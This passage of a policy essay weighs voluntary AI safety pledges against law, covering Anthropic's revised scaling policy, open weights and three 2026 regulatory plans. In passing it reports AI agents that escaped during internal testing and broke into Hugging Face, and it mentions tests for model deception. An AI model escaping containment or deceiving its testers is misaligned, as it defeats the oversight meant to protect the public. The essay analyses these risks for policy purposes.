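Version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), removed it. The company now lists the measures it plans to take regardless of competitors. A separate list contains stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. It promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations:

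- Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor, and it cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that all its competitors at this level can make such an argument, and its own measures fall short of theirs.

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are a month apart, and one rival has poor safeguards. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic is not well ahead and its competitors are not all careful. A single developer that ignores safety is therefore enough to release Anthropic from its commitment to wait, even though this is when outsiders would most want someone to stop.

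When evidence about rivals is unclear, OpenAI's clause keeps the company's safeguards in place, while Anthropic's promises don't require a delay. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival is careless before it relaxes anything, and Anthropic's duty to delay begins only when it has strong evidence about its rivals. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies.

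One of the three main reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for the change was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were still unclear. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

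Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety, and the difficulty of implementing the strictest safeguards. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. The company could have kept its promise by defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but it said this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit.

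All three reasons rest on an argument about collective action. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. Economists found the same free-rider problem in pollution agreements, and the argument is sound within its limits. But Anthropic wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the commitment because it expected to face this problem, before any rival had forced it to choose.

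Critics objected to the broken promise as much as to the new text. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions. The Index's reviewers accused the leading companies of "moving goalposts" and told Anthropic to reverse the change. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

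Russell's description is too strong for Anthropic's policy, which allows the company to hold a model back but seldom requires it to. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in other cases, and the version in force since July says it would "strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic also limited the release of Mythos that April, although no promise clearly required it to. This is some evidence that a company can act cautiously without a binding commitment, though restricting a release is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping development.

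The revision also added duties. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and for the most capable models it must let outside reviewers examine the report with few or no redactions. Outsiders may learn more from these reports than they did from the pause promise. But if they conclude from a report that the risk is too high, they can no longer point to a provision specifying what the company must do about it.

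Anthropic also keeps this policy separate from its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers the requirements of SB 53 and similar laws. A developer that divides its promises this way can put the minimum in the document that a state attorney general enforces and its more ambitious goals in one it can revise with less legal risk.

Support for the EU's code has lasted better than developers' pledges to pause. Meta refused to sign the code, but none of the large American signatories left as a result, whereas four leading developers weakened their pause pledges within about two years. One likely reason is that the code is backed by law. Another is that a developer can follow the code and still release its models on schedule, while a pause could make it lose its position in the market. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive all supported some option to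 slow down or pause, but the Future of Life Institute notes that none of the companies had committed to going first.

### Chinese developers and published weights

Chinese developers have signed more safety commitments than Western accounts sometimes suggest. Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories listed in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Zhipu, signed AI Safety Commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised, among other things, to set up safety teams, red-team their models and be more open about what the models can do.

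The Future of Life Institute found no published safety frameworks from the signatories Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek by June 2026, although Z.ai had promised one at Seoul. Most of the other Seoul signatories have published one. Z.ai still answered the Index survey, and the reviewers found it more open than its Chinese peers.

China also has binding rules. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering most chatbots to the Chinese public, though the assessments concentrate on prohibited content. The Index's reviewers attributed the Chinese companies' ratings largely to this regulation and criticised the companies for deferring to it entirely. A Chinese developer that meets its own government's requirements gains little at home from a Western pledge. The EU's AI Act applies to it if it sells in the EU, but an American state can do little about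 a company with no assets or staff within its reach.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can use the model far beyond the places where the developer sells anything, and the developer can't take the copies back or stop users from removing the safeguards. If nine developers keep a dangerous ability behind filters and a tenth publishes weights with the same ability six months later, the filters have delayed unrestricted access to that ability by six months.

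A six-month delay can help a good deal when the danger is that a model finds flaws in software, because defenders can use the time to repair them. Anthropic gave Mythos to vetted organisations first for this reason. Delay helps less against biological weapons, because nobody can patch human bodies the way they patch software, and vaccines take time to develop and distribute.

Published weights also weaken OpenAI's clause. The clause obliges OpenAI to stay more protective than the careless rival, but once users can remove the rival's safeguards, almost any filter meets that condition. The main remaining restraint is OpenAI's own judgement of whether a change would meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI can more easily conclude that it would not when an unprotected model already exists.

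Mistral makes a reasonable case for the other side. It told Axios that businesses using its models can add the safety controls their work requires, and that "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" is itself a risk. Outsiders can test published weights for as long as they like without asking the developer for access, which evaluators of closed models can seldom do. This makes dangerous abilities easier to find, but only after the model is public.

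## The case for and against relying on voluntary uptake

Supporters and critics of voluntary standards both accept that some developers will refuse to sign and that others will back out. But supporters compare the standards with the laws that legislatures would realistically pass, while critics compare them with the protection they think the danger requires.

### Arguments for starting with voluntary standards

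In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who later joined Anthropic, set out the reasoning behind safety frameworks in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. An if-then commitment is a promise to take specific precautions if a model turns out to have a given dangerous ability, and to delay the model if the precautions aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure customers couldn't easily get that help.

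People who disagree about the danger can agree on a promise to delay only if a dangerous ability appears. Suppose a delay would cost a developer $100 million. An executive who sees a 5% chance that the ability will appear would expect the promise to cost $5 million. He might accept that but reject an immediate pause, which would cost the full $100 million. A colleague who puts the chance at 80% would still get a delay if the ability appeared. Karnofsky wanted companies to make such promises early, while the details were still rough, and improve them with practice.

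Trial and error improved understanding of what should trigger companies' safety commitments, but it also weakened the commitments themselves. Anthropic's threshold for biological risk proved ambiguous, so a law that had copied it in 2023 would have contained a faulty trigger. But Anthropic then gave this ambiguity as one reason for dropping its firm promise to pause.

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) make a broader case for private standards, which they call a "second-best" approach. Their ideal system would be democratically accountable, expert, quick to adapt and cheap to enforce. They argue that these qualities conflict, because democratic procedures take time and the people who know the technology best often have interests of their own. The economist Harold Demsetz called it a fallacy to reject a real institution for falling short of an ideal that nobody can build.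 Mueller and Yoo instead compare private standards with ordinary regulation, and argue that private standards draw on more expertise, adapt faster and cross borders more easily. Rival standards can also compete until companies find out which works best.

Mueller and Yoo's precedents include the internet, mobile networks and encryption. Companies in those fields had a strong reason to conform, since a phone that ignores the wireless standard can't make calls. A model works just as well if its developer skips a test for biological risks, so the market does much less to enforce a testing standard. Mueller and Yoo accept that private standards are non-binding and that industry can dominate the drafting, but they think open procedures and government support can reduce both problems. Their argument therefore gives little support to the White House accord, which Mark Zuckerberg drafted privately.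 Open drafting can also be slow, as the wait for Europe's harmonised standards shows.

Voluntary agreements can also be reached when a law cannot be passed. The White House got six signatures and a set of deadlines in the autumn of 2026, while *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported no new laws in the eleven weeks after Dario Amodei's September call for a slowdown. The political outlook has since changed, because Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes one policy scholar who expects President Trump to veto any AI regulation and another who thinks Republicans may now cooperate. If a law becomes possible in 2027, the accord will be harder to defend as better than nothing.

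*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives a different argument for acting first, which is that competitors will copy a good example. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

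Some evidence fits the view that one developer's voluntary commitments spread to other developers and to government. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. The White House accord called for outside evaluators 17 days later. However, Anthropic's example may not explain these steps, because the British government had also been asking for frameworks in 2023, and the break-ins of summer 2026 gave every developer a reason to want outside checks.

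Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the strategy requires Anthropic to race towards superintelligence, which encourages others to race too. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence on its rivals and that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but he thinks Anthropic's record justifies the trade-off. Whether it does depends on how much rivals copy its safety practices, and a published framework is much easier to copy than a delay.

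### Arguments against relying on them

Amodei himself makes the main argument against relying on his example. In a passage Stanton quotes, he writes that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, because "the defection of one company" is enough to put the public at risk.

Suppose each of the accord's six signatories independently has a 90% chance of keeping a promise in a given year. The chance that all six keep it is 53% (0.9⁶) over one year and 28% over two. These odds matter when one careless developer could cause the harm, for example by letting a swarm of agents escape. They matter less for a promise to publish test results, because the public would get most of the benefit if five of the six companies complied. Competition is therefore a much stronger objection to pledges on containment or pausing than to pledges on reporting.

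Even a company that supports a rule may voluntarily adopt a weaker version of it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law that makes developers wait after training a much stronger model before they use it to help build the next one. He proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily adopted 14 days, less than a quarter of the proposed minimum (Parekh 2026, in *AI*, citing Reuters).

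Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it suggests that a company can slow down a little without investors punishing it.

Critics also complain that companies write themselves lenient terms. Basu summed up the accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The carmakers' easy interim range is open to the same criticism. But this criticism is more about who drafts the standards than about their being voluntary. Independent experts led the drafting of the EU's code, which was much stricter, and Meta refused to sign it. A demanding standard risks losing signatories, while a lenient one can attract them without changing what they do. A law avoids this problem because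 developers can't opt out, although a demanding bill can also fail, as SB 1047 did.

The third objection is that pledges relieve the pressure for a law. Campaigners who want to halt frontier development argue that safety frameworks make continued development look moderate and a pause look extreme. Yoshua Bengio, who later helped lead the drafting of the EU code, takes a less absolute view. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), he, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues asked developers for if-then commitments until regulation was ready. They also wanted governments to be able to license the most capable future systems and halt their development.

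Events in California and the Senate give little sign so far that pledges have prevented AI laws. The carmakers' pledge, which the industry offered as a substitute for regulation, is a better example of a pledge delaying a law. A pledge seems most likely to replace a law when both sides treat it as final. Bengio and colleagues' approach avoids this only if someone decides in advance what will end the voluntary period.

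### Three plans for moving from pledges to law

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Amodei and the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) each published a plan in 2026 that combines voluntary practice with legal requirements. The plans differ most on how soon developers would have to comply.

| | Hassabis's plan | Amodei's outline | ARI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts as voluntary | Giving a standards body up to 30 days with a model before release | Embedded evaluators and a 14-day wait at Anthropic | Nothing, though the rules draw on developers' existing practice |
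| What makes it mandatory | Formal adoption once the tests prove effective | An act of Congress | An act of Congress |
| Who enforces it | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Government agencies, with outside testers they license | A federal regulator with its own examiners |
| What happens to a refuser | Nothing specific at first; later, no access to the US market | The government can block the model's release, training or internal use | Penalties and, in an emergency, an order to stop |

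#### Hassabis and the FINRA model

Hassabis modelled his plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes how FINRA uses members' fees to write and enforce rules, license professionals, watch markets for manipulation and resolve disputes. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. Almost every firm that trades securities for the public has to belong, so expulsion puts a firm out of that business.

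In 1938 Congress let brokers form self-regulating associations whose members could deny outsiders the trade discounts they gave each other. FINRA's predecessor began as one of these associations. Membership was optional, but brokers who stayed out lost money. Congress made membership compulsory for nearly all brokers in 1983.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis wants AI to make the same transition much faster. A new standards body would classify models as frontier models by their scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks. It would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology and signs of deception. Developers would help design the first tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass. It could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

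Rivals including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised Hassabis's proposal for an AI standards body (Peers, *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*). Three days after he published it in July, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal on the same template (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Hassabis told Axios he hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

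The weak point is the move from voluntary to compulsory review. Hassabis writes that formalisation "could quickly follow" once the tests prove effective and robust, but he sets no deadline and doesn't name who would decide. The carmakers' pledge was to give way to a law if it failed, and everyone could see from the emissions figures whether it had. Hassabis's review would become compulsory if it succeeded, so a developer that wanted to delay this could always argue that the tests weren't robust yet. This would be easy to argue if the body replaced its tests every few months, as he suggests. Setting a date in advance would help, as would a penalty for staying out during the voluntary period, like the brokers' lost discounts.

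An AI body would also depend more on each of its funders than FINRA does. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can offend almost any one of them without risking much of its funding. If six frontier developers shared the cost of an AI body equally, each would provide about 17% of its budget. Hassabis's proposal to put independent experts and open-source representatives on the board would help, but it doesn't give them a majority.

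His compulsory test also comes before release, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped during internal testing. FINRA faced a similar gap with Bernard Madoff. It oversaw his brokerage, but he ran his fraud through an investment-advice business that FINRA said was outside its authority.

#### Amodei's legislative outline

Amodei wants the government to have the final say from the start. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared his July position to an aviation regulator for AI that could block releases from its first day. According to Stanton, his November outline would also require developers to assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using one internally. Agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and the government could block training and internal use as well as sales. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions, to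 prevent arbitrary or secret ones like the one Anthropic experienced in June.

The outline would also require embedded evaluators at every frontier developer and the 60-to-90-day wait. A final principle would limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry. This part of Amodei's programme can hardly begin as a voluntary pledge, because competitors who agree to slow their products down may break competition law. He wrote in September that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

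The wait would be hard to enforce. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models already produce most of the code at major AI companies. An inspector would have to verify that engineers were using the previous model instead of the new one, and lawmakers would have to define how much stronger a model must be before the wait applies. Embedded evaluators could use the company's internal records to check which model engineers were using. Defining the threshold would require an agreed measure of capability, which evaluators have found difficult even for a single skill such as hacking.

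In passages quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei opposes broad federal pre-emption of state law and would let states go further than federal law in most areas. He also rejects a safe harbour, writing that compliance with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability. Under his approach, a developer that passed every federal test could still lose a negligence case.

#### The ARI blueprint

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes regulation without a voluntary period. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks in five areas: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, automated AI research, manipulation, and loss of control. The rules would cover developers that have started or finished training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each framework would have to define its thresholds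 by test results or model behaviour and state when the developer will stop.

Voluntary practice would still shape these rules. The regulator would regularly update the standards based on what developers had published and shown to be feasible, and no update could reduce the public's protection. If one developer proved that a stronger sandbox worked, the next update could require it of everyone. The rule against reducing protection would end the quiet weakening of commitments, but it could also discourage experiments, because a developer that tries an expensive precaution might have to keep it permanently. A developer would have reason to adopt a precaution first if it would cost rivals more, and to withhold its results if it would cost them less.

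Under ARI's proposal, government examiners would check both whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Illinois's auditors will check only the first. If enough competent private verifiers emerge, they could take over much of the compliance checking, but they would never judge whether a framework is good enough. Developers would pay them through a fund run by the regulator. As in Amodei's outline, passing would not protect developers from lawsuits.

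In an emergency, named senior officials could order a developer to stop training or to withdraw a model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under this rule, June's export controls on Fable 5 would have ended after three days, instead of 18, unless the Commerce Department had gone to court.

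The blueprint needs far more staff than CAISI now has. ARI wants a dedicated oversight team modelled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks. The blueprint would fund and staff the examiners by statute. If Congress passed the rules without the money, the standards would go largely unchecked. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

### The charge of regulatory capture

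By the end of November, Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, had all called for some form of binding limits or regulation. Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that industry leaders shape the rules to suit themselves. In a post quoted by VandeHei and Allen, he wrote that the requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses are building.

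This makes economic sense. If an assessment costs $3 million a year, it takes 0.03% of revenue from a developer that earns $10 billion and 30% from a start-up that earns $10 million. A company that already pays for such assessments also gains when its rivals have to pay for them.

The usual reply is that the rules would exempt small companies. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked legislators to reduce the burden on non-frontier firms, and Hassabis would exempt all non-frontier models. A start-up that adapts a published model to process insurance claims would spend far less on training than the $100 million in ARI's test. For a developer just over that threshold, the $3 million assessment would add at most 3% to training costs. Sacks's objection is stronger against Hassabis's plan, which has no spending threshold, so a small laboratory that built a very capable model cheaply would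 face the same tests as Google.

The exemptions create a different problem because, as VandeHei and Allen point out, safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and customise until few guardrails remain. Exempting these models meets Sacks's objection but leaves that risk in place, while covering them imposes the costs he objects to. A benchmark threshold addresses the risk better than a spending threshold does, but is worse at addressing the unfairness.

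Amodei's outline also contains provisions that a company seeking protection would be unlikely to choose. It would let the government stop Anthropic's own training, expose the company to stricter state laws and leave it open to lawsuits. The wait before using a new model would mainly affect the leading developer if it applied only to models well beyond the existing ones. These provisions don't prove that Anthropic's motives are pure, and its executives may expect Congress to drop the ones they like least. But legislators can judge a rule by its effects without knowing why a company supports it.

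Leading companies can shape voluntary standards to suit themselves too, and the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia helped write the accord that Sacks praised. Most of the industry had no chance to read the accord and lobby against it in advance, whereas a start-up can do both with a bill before the vote.
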